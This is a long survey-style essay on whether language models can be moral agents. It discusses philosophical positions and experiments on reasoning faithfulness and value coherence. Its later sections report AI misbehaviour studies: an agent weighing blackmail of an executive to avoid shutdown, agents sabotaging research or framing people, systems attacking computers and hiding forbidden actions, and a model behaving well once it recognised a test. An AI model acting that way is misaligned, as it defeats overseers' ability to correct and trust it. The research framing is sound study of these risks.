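Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as though it had them. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. Keshet answers that the stance is a tool for prediction and cannot show that the supposed beliefs mean anything to the system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that the success of the intentional stance is evidence of real agency, though not what agency consists in, just as physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much. Keshet's objection therefore works against Dennett's definition, but the stance's success is still evidence of agency.

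Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about the internal states that connect inputs to outputs, and they can ask what "meaningful to the system" adds once a state guides the system's other states and its actions in the right way. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis but takes no position on what that basis is, which makes it hard to say which test a model has failed.

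Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, provided it came about in the right way, typically through a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but denies that models meet the condition, because statistical correlations, not "reasons-responsive control", govern their behaviour. Keshet intends this reply to exclude models even on an undemanding view of free will. But Keshet assumes that a statistical process cannot also respond to reasons, which is open to challenge.

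### Can a statistical system respond to reasons?

A neuroscientist could in principle describe, cell by cell, everything that happens in the user's brain as they decide to tell the friend, without mentioning that the friend is making plans based on a false belief. Nobody would conclude that the friend's false belief was not the user's reason for telling them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the parallel inference about models the Redescription Fallacy. The fallacy is to conclude that a system cannot model a cognitive capacity merely because its operations can also be described less abstractly, for example as statistical calculation or next-token prediction. The paper recommends examining how trained models behave and what happens inside them.

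Critics who say that a large language model "only predicts tokens" are choosing one of several possible descriptions. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a stricter reductionist could deny that models predict tokens at all and say that they only crunch numbers. If a model's training objective justifies calling it a predictor, other facts about what it does may justify a richer description.

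*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that a deflating explanation displaces a mental one only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the deflating explanation is better. Explaining a model's output as next-token prediction often doesn't compete with a mental explanation, because next-token prediction covers so many tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is logic. A model could learn to reason as a way of predicting such text, though it might not.

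The deflating explanation also tends to fail the second condition, because it fits whatever the model does. Suppose the user adds that the friend already knows about the other woman. The model might then withdraw its advice or repeat it word for word, and "It predicts the next token" would be true either way. The hypothesis that the model responds to the friend's false belief predicts only the withdrawal, so an experiment could refute it.

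However, facts about training do sometimes undermine explanations of a model's output in terms of mental states. Models learn from many descriptions of pain and joy, which explains well how they can produce such descriptions without feeling anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this example. The same reasoning supports Keshet on moral language. People often write sentences like "I stand by what I said", so when a model writes one, it is poor evidence that the model is committed to anything.

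A mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks an ability either, because a familiar pattern can override an ability the system has. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on the injured son says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the story had been changed so that the mother died. People make a similar mistake when they say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, overlooking that it was Noah. Models whose moral verdicts shifted after a story about a foul smell may also have an ability that was overridden. But repeated failures are stronger evidence that an ability is absent. A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's has probably not learned arithmetic.

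List offers a positive account of what to look for. A system has free will if it is an agent with something like beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and goals. The last condition has a fairly precise meaning. A person's intention to vote "yes" controls the raising of their arm if two things are true:

- Without the intention, they would not have raised it.
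- With the intention, they would also have raised it in other, similar circumstances.

A researcher could look for the same pattern in a language model. They would have to find an internal state that represents the friend as deceived, suppress it to see whether the model still advises telling her, and check whether the state leads to similar advice when the wording and setting change.

List argues that even a computer running a fixed program can meet the requirement of having alternative actions. A description in terms of beliefs and goals is coarser than one in terms of circuits, so many detailed states of the machine count as the same combination of beliefs and goals. Some of those states lead to one action and some to another, so more than one action is possible at the coarser level. A sceptic may suspect that this only reflects the observer's ignorance of the details. List answers that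 the right level is the one that best explains the system, and withholds free will from thermostats and chess computers because explanations that mention no choices work just as well for them.

List does not claim that current models have free will. He regards free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral thought. Grzankowski and colleagues defend attributing beliefs and desires to models in a thin sense, but they class moral agency and rational deliberation among the states that may require much more.

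Calling a model "statistical" is therefore not enough to support the fourth premise. Researchers can test whether a given model responds to reasons by changing the reasons it is given and seeing whether its judgements change. Keshet can still insist that a moral agent also needs meaning and ownership, which such experiments do not directly measure.

### Moral zombies

Keshet never lists consciousness as a condition, although the demand for states that are meaningful to the system itself comes close. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes the requirement explicit. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a human being that has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep secrets and betray friends just as people do, but would never feel sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks such a creature is conceivable but could not be a moral agent, and regards algorithms as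 moral zombies of a limited kind, which take over some human decisions without feeling anything. The reasoning can be put in four steps:

1. To act for a moral reason, a being must care about it and understand why it matters.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care or understand in this way.
3. Algorithms feel nothing, as far as anyone has evidence.
4. Algorithms therefore cannot act for moral reasons and are not moral agents.

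In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. The person's struggle serves as an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve aching arms and no idea what they feel like. An algorithm's so-called values are only items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. Even a perfect zombie that steps off someone's foot when asked would arguably not be responding to that person's pain, if it had never felt pain itself.

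Part of Véliz's case is dated. Véliz was writing about systems such as software that finds poor people to whom colleges can sell nearly worthless degrees, and argued that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. Users can now change a chatbot's answer by arguing with it, but Anthropic's work on sycophancy showed that they can also change it merely by complaining, so a changed answer does not establish that an argument persuaded the model. The second step, on which the case mainly rests, does not depend on how easily a system changes its answers.

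Véliz argues that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, using the example of psychopaths, who know what others consider wrong but feel no remorse. Some psychopaths have a higher IQ than most people, yet some philosophers deny that psychopaths are full moral agents. But psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, so their case cannot show that full moral agency requires sentience (the capacity for such feelings). Véliz accepts that sentience may be only the foundation for the moral emotions psychopaths lack.

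There is also a practical worry that blaming algorithms would let the people who build and deploy them escape blame. This risk is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it isn't evidence about what an algorithm can do. Holding a machine responsible also doesn't have to excuse anyone else, since a company does not escape blame just because the employee who caused the harm is a moral agent too.

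### Four capacities without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines philosophers and engineers who can give a robot any capacity except consciousness, and argues that they could still build a moral agent. The robot would need to be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Semler is discussing what is possible, and says that simple chatbots are not moral agents. The account still helps identify what would count as evidence of moral agency in a more capable model.

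On the standard theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. These states need not feel like anything. People can believe that Switzerland is a country, and so pack a passport, without the belief feeling like anything. They can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without craving it.

To find such states in a model, researchers would look for internal representations that stay stable when the wording changes and that guide what the model does. List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found representations of place and time in language models, including individual units that encoded coordinates. These are at least candidates for beliefs about geography. Goals are harder to establish. A bacterium has basic agency because it continuously adjusts to its surroundings to survive. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship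 between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI lacks even this, because developers fix an AI system's objectives in advance. If an AI agent kept trying new ways to protect the friend's privacy after the first one failed, that would be some evidence of a goal. It would not show that the goal was the agent's own in Formosa and colleagues' sense, which involves reflecting on one's values and revising them.

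**Moral concepts.** A being possesses a concept if it can use it accurately and flexibly. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. To possess moral concepts, Semler adds, a being must also be able to tell moral rules from conventions. Semler rejects the possible objection that a being without feelings can no more grasp wrongness than a blind person can grasp redness. A blind person does have the concept of red, Semler replies, although part of it is missing, and can learn that red is associated with anger and work out why.

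Possession of moral concepts is probably the easiest capacity to test in a model. A researcher could ask whether a charity, a twin or a future self can be betrayed, and could describe a betrayal without using the word to see whether the model recognises it. GPT-4 has already explained adequately why robbing someone is wrong and why wearing a T-shirt to a funeral is a different kind of offence. Semler grants that some existing systems use moral concepts appropriately, but does not claim that they possess them.

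**Responsiveness to moral reasons** requires an agent to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and adjust its decision accordingly. In Semler's example, Aleks can get home quickly by a path where he would injure a bystander, or slowly by a path where nobody gets hurt. He might notice the bystander but not treat the injury as a reason to take the longer path, or he might treat it as a reason and still take the shorter one.

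For a language model, listing the relevant features of a case is relevant only to the first part. The second requires the model to recognise whether each feature counts for or against an action. The fact that the friend already knows, for example, counts against telling her. The third requires the model's verdict, and an AI agent's conduct, to change when the reasons do. A change in the verdict is not enough if the user's displeasure would have produced it too. On a related point, Monti (2026) draws on Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* to argue that current chatbots adapt to what users type but do not reflect on the norms that guide them and reorient themselves.

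Semler measures **moral understanding** by Hills's six abilities and points out that none of them requires feeling. Testing a model for these abilities would require cases so new that it could not have learned the explanations from its training text. A model that passed might still not meet Hills's further requirement that it judge the moral claim to be true.

Semler and Véliz disagree most sharply about whether a moral agent needs to experience pleasure and pain. Semler observes that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz requires only some experience of pleasure and pain, not the same experience as the one who suffers. Semler then asks why a little pain of one's own should make such a difference. Someone who has been sad cannot claim on that basis to understand depression, and a man can learn what is unjust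 about how colleagues treat a woman at work, although he has never been in her position.

As Semler admits, these examples all concern people who have felt something, so a defender of Véliz can say that they extend what they know from their own lives. A being with no experiences would have nothing to extend. It could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is usually wrong. That seems enough for working out what one ought to do. Semler and Véliz disagree about whether it is also enough for understanding why, and Semler claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. Testing a model's answers could not settle the disagreement, because a perfect moral zombie would by definition pass.

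Semler's four capacities do not obviously meet Keshet's requirements either, since they do not include taking an action as one's own. Semler could reply that a system owns its actions enough to be responsible for them if it acts on its own beliefs and intentions. Keshet would answer that the beliefs must first mean something to the system, so the two disagree about more than consciousness.

If Semler is right, there could be beings that have moral duties but cannot be wronged, because they cannot suffer. Formosa and colleagues explore the same possibility. *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, also by Semler, argues that people would still have grounds to reserve certain decisions for human moral agents, partly because such beings would differ from humans in moral status and in feeling.

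### Judging behaviour alone

A transport authority that wants to let a language model drive a bus may not be able to wait for philosophers to agree. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes to assess such systems by what they observably do, on ten criteria:

- **Moral concordance:** its conduct stays within the range of ethically defensible human responses.
- **Context sensitivity:** it adjusts to morally relevant circumstances.
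- **Normative integrity:** it keeps to a defined set of values and resists biases in its training data.
- **Metaethical awareness:** it acknowledges reasonable disagreement and the limits of what it knows.
- **Systemic resilience:** it behaves well under attack or stress.
- **Trustworthiness:** its record on the other criteria justifies relying on it.
- **Corrigibility:** people can correct or retrain it.
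- **Partial transparency:** it gives a usable account of its decisions.
- **Functional autonomy:** it handles complex tasks without constant supervision.
- **Moral imagination:** it finds sound responses to new dilemmas and can criticise flawed norms.

An autonomous bus would show context sensitivity by giving a wheelchair user extra time on a snowy day, or by distinguishing a playful push between friends from a threatening one between strangers. Testers could measure resilience by giving the system malicious instructions, and corrigibility by how quickly its behaviour improves after feedback. Brophy acknowledges that measures for many of the criteria are still undeveloped. In the paper's supplementary material, GPT-4o handles the bus scenarios impressively, but its written answers do not establish how it would drive.

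Brophy assumes that the system is not a moral agent and speaks of "simulating" moral agency, so the proposal does not contradict Keshet or Véliz. Brophy replaces their question with whether a system is fit for use, which regulators can investigate without a theory of mind.

That gain has a drawback, which is clearest in what Brophy calls "sound confabulation", an explanation that justifies a decision well but may not describe what produced it. Suppose the bus's brakes fail and it must hit either five students or a woman with a baby. It swerves towards the woman and afterwards reports that it prioritised minimising casualties. If it actually swerved because the road on that side looked more like the roads in its training data, the explanation would still count as sound. But an inspector who believed it would expect the bus to spare the larger group next time, and the bus might not do so if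 the road looked different. The approach does not require the stated reason to match the cause, so it also gives up moral competence as Haas and colleagues define it, along with a basis for predicting what the system will do in untested cases.

Brophy answers the charge of "moral fakery" by arguing that people also make up their reasons afterwards, and that an actor who reliably behaved virtuously would be good enough. Psychologists do find that people often rationalise, but that is usually a reason to trust people's explanations less, not to lower the standard for machines. The actor is a better comparison, and for many jobs reliable good behaviour may be all the public needs.

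The approach also gives up on holding the system itself accountable for what it does. Brophy sets moral responsibility aside and expects designers, companies and regulators to bear it. When the bus injures someone, the victim can demand an explanation and compensation from those parties, but the bus's own explanation commits nobody to anything.

### The positions compared

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sorts views on AI moral agency into two broad groups. Accommodating views hold that a sufficiently complex functional organisation could provide what moral agency needs, while sceptical views hold that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons. People in both groups can deny that today's systems are moral agents. Formosa and colleagues, for example, think that artificial moral agents are possible but deny that any exist. They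 suggest that a future system without consciousness might have a limited form of moral agency if it combined learned behaviour with explicit ethical principles and could weigh moral considerations across a wide range of new cases.

| Position | What it requires | Do current models meet it? | What evidence could change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keshet | States that mean something to the system itself, and actions it takes as its own | No | Signs of meaning that does not depend on human interpreters, and of a standpoint from which the system endorses or disowns its outputs; good behaviour would not be enough |
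| Véliz | The capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and perhaps moral emotions | No, as far as anyone can tell | Evidence of sentience, which may require a body |
| Semler | Action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding | Simple chatbots do not; open for more capable systems | Goals that persist across situations, and verdicts and conduct that change when, and because, the moral reasons change |
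| List, on free will only | Beliefs and goals, alternatives to choose from, and control over actions | Left open | Proof that internal states resembling beliefs and goals make the difference to what a model does, or that explanations without them work just as well |
| Formosa and colleagues, on limited moral agency | Flexible moral deliberation in many kinds of new situation | No | A system that weighs moral considerations well in situations its developers did not foresee |
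| Monti, on communicative agency | Reflection on one's own norms, and the ability to reorient oneself | No | A model that revises its norms after reflecting on them, and not just to suit the user |
| Brophy, on fitness for use | Reliable and correctable behaviour on ten criteria, without moral agency | Partly, though measures are undeveloped | Long trials in real settings, including deliberate attacks |

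## Whether models weigh options and act on what they conclude

Experiments can test whether a model does some of what people do when they make a moral decision, though they cannot settle whether a moral agent must be able to feel pain. Suppose the user in the cheating-partner case sees that they could tell the friend, speak to the boyfriend first or keep quiet. They weigh the friend's claim to be told against the chance that they misread what they saw, and decide to tell her because she is about to sign a lease. They ring her that evening. When a colleague describes a similar problem a week later, they give similar advice.

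Any part of this can fail on its own. Some people see only one option, and others list the reasons on both sides but then follow their mood. Many reach a conclusion and never act on it. The table lists what would count as evidence of each part in a model, and what an observer could mistake for that evidence.

| Part of deliberation | Evidence that a model does it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
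| Representing more than one option | Several options appear in its reasoning trace or internal states, and removing one can change the outcome | A list of options that plays no role in the outcome |
| Comparing options by reasons | Strengthening a reason makes the option it supports more likely | A reaction to words that often accompany that option |
| Settling on one because of the comparison | Changing the comparison changes the verdict | A justification that merely fits the verdict |
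| Holding to it elsewhere | The same priorities reappear in reworded questions and related cases | A stock answer that ignores relevant differences |
| Acting on it | A model with access to tools does what it concluded | Obedience to an instruction that happens to agree |

A system that neither weighs options nor acts on what it concludes is not making moral decisions. Even a system that does both could lack the commitments that Keshet requires of an agent.

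Signs that models weigh options are easy to find. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a fictional scenario in which an AI agent reading a company's email learns that an executive, Kyle, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model lists five options, including blackmailing Kyle, telling the company's leaders about the affair, and complying. It gives reasons against blackmail and decides to comply. Few readers would doubt that a person who wrote this had deliberated, but a model can also produce such text because it has learned what deliberation looks like. Researchers therefore need to find out whether the reasoning affects the outcome.

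### Does the written reasoning produce the verdict?

A reasoning trace can influence the answer that follows it, but the reasons stated in the trace may not be the ones that led to the answer. A model might be very likely to recommend telling the friend regardless of what the trace contains, and the trace might only supply reasons that fit that recommendation.

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one way to check this. Researchers rewrite the question to change the factor presented as decisive in the trace, then check whether the model's answers to both versions match what its reasoning implied. If the reason given for telling the friend the truth is that she is making plans based on a false belief, her boyfriend could already have confessed in the new version. If the model recommended telling her in 90 of 100 runs on the original version but only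 15 of 100 on the new one, that would support the stated reason. A fall from 90 to 85 would suggest that something else produced most of the recommendations.

Researchers can also insert a passage of altered reasoning and let the model continue, as in *RFEval* (2026), a general test not designed for moral questions. For the cheating-partner case, the passage might argue that a glimpse from a moving bus is too little evidence to act on. The reasoning has causal influence if the model then changes its stance, either in its later reasoning or in its answer. *RFEval* also requires stance consistency, which a model lacks if it argues for keeping quiet and then recommends telling her. The measure of causal influence can mislead, because a model that keeps its answer after spotting a flaw in the inserted argument may appear uninfluenced. A gullible model that follows any argument will also appear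 to reason its way to its answers.

A stated reason failed such a test in an example from outside ethics. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model had to judge whether one statement followed from another, and its reasoning treated location as a key feature. The model gave the same answer to a version with stronger evidence for the conclusion, so it did not seem to rely much on location. The paper's method trains models to write reasoning from which a second model can predict their answers to altered questions. After this training, one model argued for "yes", stated that it was deferring to the user's opinion, and answered "no". Deferring to the user is a poor way to reach a verdict, but a user who asked for moral advice would at least learn that the model was repeating their view.

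Evaluations of moral reasoning seldom include tests like these. In *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey by Snoswell and colleagues, which found that evaluations that examine models' justifications usually check for consistency or invented facts, or collect subjective ratings. They do not test whether the reasoning supports the decision. Kierans and colleagues recommend scoring the deliberation and the verdict separately, which would expose a correct verdict that came with poor reasoning. But a model could get full marks for both even if the reasoning did not affect the verdict, so researchers would still need to change the reasons and see whether the verdict changes.

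The same gap affects attempts to grade models' moral development. Psychologists who follow Lawrence Kohlberg sort the reasons people give for moral choices into stages, and the highest stage appeals to universal principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) warns that a model may use such language because of its post-training, and that a fluent justification need not be causally connected to the output. If so, the grade describes the justification and not the process that led to the verdict.

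Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude, everyday moral conflicts in three question formats that did not change the moral facts. The models' verdicts still depended considerably on the format. Three of the models showed their reasoning traces, which sometimes contained signs that the model was checking its work. When such signs appeared in all three formats, the verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they appeared in none. One model, QwQ-32B, repeatedly went back over the alternatives with phrases such as "but wait" without reaching a stable conclusion, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva call its reasoning performative.

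A possible, less damning explanation for those percentages is that models check more when a case is difficult, and verdicts on difficult cases may be less stable anyway. People also hesitate most over the questions on which they are most likely to change their minds. To find out whether checking helps, researchers would have to compare answers to the same cases with and without it. Even so, the result shows that a model can appear careful in its trace and still give an unstable verdict.

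A trace also may not contain all of a model's reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to monitor models by reading what they write. Even if a trace only accompanies a verdict, the model may have weighed the options internally. Lindsey's team therefore examines models' internal activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. In the cheating-partner case, this might show whether a model represents keeping quiet as an option before it produces the word "tell".

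### Do the same priorities reappear?

Someone who thinks a friend's claim to be told outweighs a boyfriend's privacy should not reverse that ranking the next day for no reason. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) look for this kind of stability in models. They test a claim, influential since 2025, that models develop coherent values as they grow larger. Evidence for it came from forcing models to choose between pairs of statements. The choices fitted a utility function, which is a consistent set of numbers for how much the model values each outcome. Ajayi and colleagues object that fitting such a function to a fixed set of choices does not show whether the values extend to new cases.

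Their method uses ladders of seven options, each with more of some valuable feature than the one below. Slides for *Incoherent Values?* show a ladder for ten minutes of human happiness. The lowest rung is faint contentment, the middle is ordinary happiness, and the highest is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt. The researchers compare each rung with the same alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. A model may value the alligator more or less than the happiness, but it should not choose the happiness less often when there is more of it.

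Each comparison has 20 trials, half of them with the options in reverse order. Suppose a model chooses the seven levels of happiness, from lowest to highest, this many times:

$$2,\ 4,\ 7,\ 10,\ 13,\ 15,\ 18$$

The numbers never fall, so this sequence passes. If the fifth number were 9 instead of 13, the sequence would fail, because the model would choose the stronger happiness less often than the ordinary kind. In symbols, if $p_t$ is the share of trials in which the model chooses rung $t$, a sequence passes when

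$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \cdots \leq p_7$$

With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, each model produces 3,000 sequences. A model that passes on 2,100 of them scores 70%.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
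| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | Not tested |

The base model, which had no post-training, scored far lower than its post-trained relative, GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Size mattered less, since GPT-5.4-Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Their failures were therefore contradictions among their own choices, not misunderstandings of the ladders.

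Turning on reasoning made the verdicts of models in the GPT-5.4 family fit together much better, which suggests that written reasoning does more than accompany verdicts the models would have given anyway. However, the gains do not show that the reasons in a trace caused the improvement, and reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5-Hybrid.

The test is strict, because a single dip in a seven-step ladder fails the whole sequence. A model with an independent 5% chance of a dip at each of the six transitions would pass only about 74% of its sequences ($0.95^6$), so a score of 74% is compatible with choices that nearly always move in the right direction. By a more lenient measure, most of the models' sequences were close to a steadily rising one.

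The test is also lenient, because a flat sequence passes. A model that always saved the alligator, however much happiness it gave up, would get full marks on that comparison. Claude Opus 4.6's choices hardly changed as the amount of the competing good increased. With reasoning on, it had the highest score but also the smallest share of sequences with a statistically detectable trend (58%). It may hold some values that no amount of the competing good outweighs, which is a coherent position, or it may pay little attention to the amounts. Because the score measures only how well a model avoids one kind of contradiction, it can reveal failures of weighing without proving that a model weighs anything.

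Coherence also varied by topic. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but only 39% on those about personal freedom. Lazar suggests that post-training may give a model coherent preferences on topics close to its training data, while on other topics it falls back on the base model's jumbled preferences. The group has not yet tested this hypothesis. If it is right, a model that gives consistent advice about honesty between friends might not have similarly consistent priorities when it has to weigh religious freedom.

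### Can a ranking explain the choices?

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a related requirement called transitivity. Suppose a model judges lying to the friend worse than hurting her, and hurting her worse than breaking the boyfriend's confidence. It should then judge lying to her worse than breaking his confidence. If it judges the opposite, no ranking of the three wrongs could have produced its judgements.

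The researchers wrote short descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical welfare. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, had to say which of two wrongs was worse. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

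In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking predicted which option the model was more likely to choose in every pair. In only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, the model chose the higher-ranked option with at least 90% probability in every pair. Only 13 sets passed a third test, which allowed a model to draw on several rankings, as a person might put loyalty first in one mood and fairness first in another.

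A success rate of 36 in 60 is far above chance, although Wasson and colleagues emphasise the failures. Only $7!$, or 5,040, of the $2^{21}$ possible patterns of preference over 21 pairs form a consistent ranking, so random preferences would pass about once in 400 attempts. The models' choices had plenty of structure, but it often depended on which option came first, which is morally irrelevant. Swapping the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong before the swap and as the second least serious after it.

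Averaging each model's 12 sets hid these problems. Four of the five models then appeared to have a clear hierarchy, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Human raters had also judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts at every level, so the hierarchy may reflect how bad the examples were more than which principles they violated. All five models ran without reasoning, so the results might be better if they could deliberate first.

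In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein makes the stronger claim that any system that predicts the next word must have intransitive preferences over actions. Someone could then exploit the system by charging it for a series of swaps, each of which it accepts, until it is back where it started with less money. Even if the argument works, it rules out only ideal rationality, which making a decision doesn't require. A person who prefers holiday A to B, B to C, and C to A can still think about them and book one.

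Some inconsistency may be desirable. In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that each has justified exceptions, provided that the model's reasons for departing from consistency are transparent. This could justify a model's ranking loyalty above fairness only when a betrayal is serious, but not a change in its ranking because two sentences have swapped places.

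### Priorities in simulated jobs

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* gives nine models a practical choice to make as an AI agent, rather than two statements to choose between. There are three scenarios: a technical support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, a monitoring agent must either act on a chemical leak or wait for approval, and an agent at a financial company has a customer who wants a direct answer about data policies. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times.

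They scored four properties from the results:

- **Stability** ($S$): rewording does not change how often the model chooses an action.
- **Monotonicity** ($M$): as the stakes rise, the model's choices stay the same or move in one direction.
- **Decisiveness** ($D$): the model does not choose each action about half the time.
- **Pareto viability** ($P$): when everyone affected prefers one action and those in authority permit it, the model chooses it.

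The overall score is the geometric mean, with negative values of $P$ counted as zero:

$$C = \left(S \times M \times D \times P\right)^{1/4}$$

A score of zero on any property makes the overall score zero. The models averaged between 0.53 and 0.75 across the three scenarios, and success in one scenario did not predict success in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in the chemical leak scenario but 0.21 in the financial company one.

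The models often responded sensibly to reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer in 96% of runs when it cost very little, but in only 2% when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. In most cases, models' choices did not swing back and forth as the stakes rose. But for eight of the nine models, rewording a scenario changed how often they chose an action by more than 50 percentage points at some level of stakes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest change was 99 points.

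The financial scenario shows that a firm verdict can also be a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 very consistently told the customer what the policy said, and often kept doing so after the legal department had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. A person who had decided to disclose the policy because it served the customer would have stopped at that point.

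*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* offers two explanations for the instability. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording of a question disturbs, or no policy beyond its reactions to particular wordings. The results fit both. Averaging over many wordings might recover an underlying policy if there is one, but Wasson and colleagues' results show that averaging can also create an order that none of the individual choices had. Researchers could learn more from the kind of experiment List's account suggests, which would check whether the same internal state guides the choice under every wording.

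### From giving advice to acting

*brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that measured rankings of models' values only sometimes predicted their behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues studied this connection by changing what a model learned about advice and measuring what it then did.

The researchers used tests in which an AI agent can misbehave to achieve its goals, as in the story about Kyle. In other scenarios, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and did not give in only reduced the rate to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

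They then tried training on conversations in which the user had the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution. This training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the examples of resisting temptation and matched their best result. It also did better on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, where training on examples close to the original test had helped less.

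This is good evidence that advice and conduct are connected in at least one model. Better moral advice made blackmail less likely, which would not be expected if giving advice were a separate skill. The result also supports Lazar's conjecture that analytical competence can help produce practical competence.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model acts because it has weighed the options. When Claude did not rewrite the advice in the training examples to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, close to where it had started. The model may therefore have learned the constitution's values, such as respect for oversight, and carried them over to the tests, where they were also at stake. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation shown to the user in the training examples, so the experiment does not establish that a reasoning trace determined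 the model's later actions.

The training may also have changed the character the model portrays. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the original test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction might. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. A model could improve in this way by continuing the story as a better character, without comparing the options in the case at hand.

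That character is not fully the model's own, at least in its answers. After training on such documents, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. We would expect the two answers to agree if a model took its values as its own, though the gap does not prove that it lacks commitments.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide further evidence that principles can affect what a model learns from examples. They trained models on documents about the principles the models should follow, then gave them identical examples of good behaviour. The models could adopt different values depending on the documents, so the examples alone did not determine which reasons the models would apply to new cases.

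Researchers could test whether a model weighs its options by changing the reasons in the story about Kyle. In the original version, the company's leaders have approved the shutdown, and the model cites their approval as a reason to comply. In a new version, Kyle could be an intruder acting without permission. A model that weighs its options should still refuse to blackmail him, but it should alert the leaders instead of complying. If it complied in both versions, its good conduct would look more like a habit of obedience than a result of weighing its options.

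Lindsey, also at Anthropic, was less encouraging in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the advice experiment's finding that training on near copies of a test produced a narrow improvement, but it makes the experiment look more like a promising exception than a general rule. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, which a model could do even if it gave excellent advice about honesty.

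Good conduct in a test is also harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in an evaluation that it had recognised as a test, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

### How people compare

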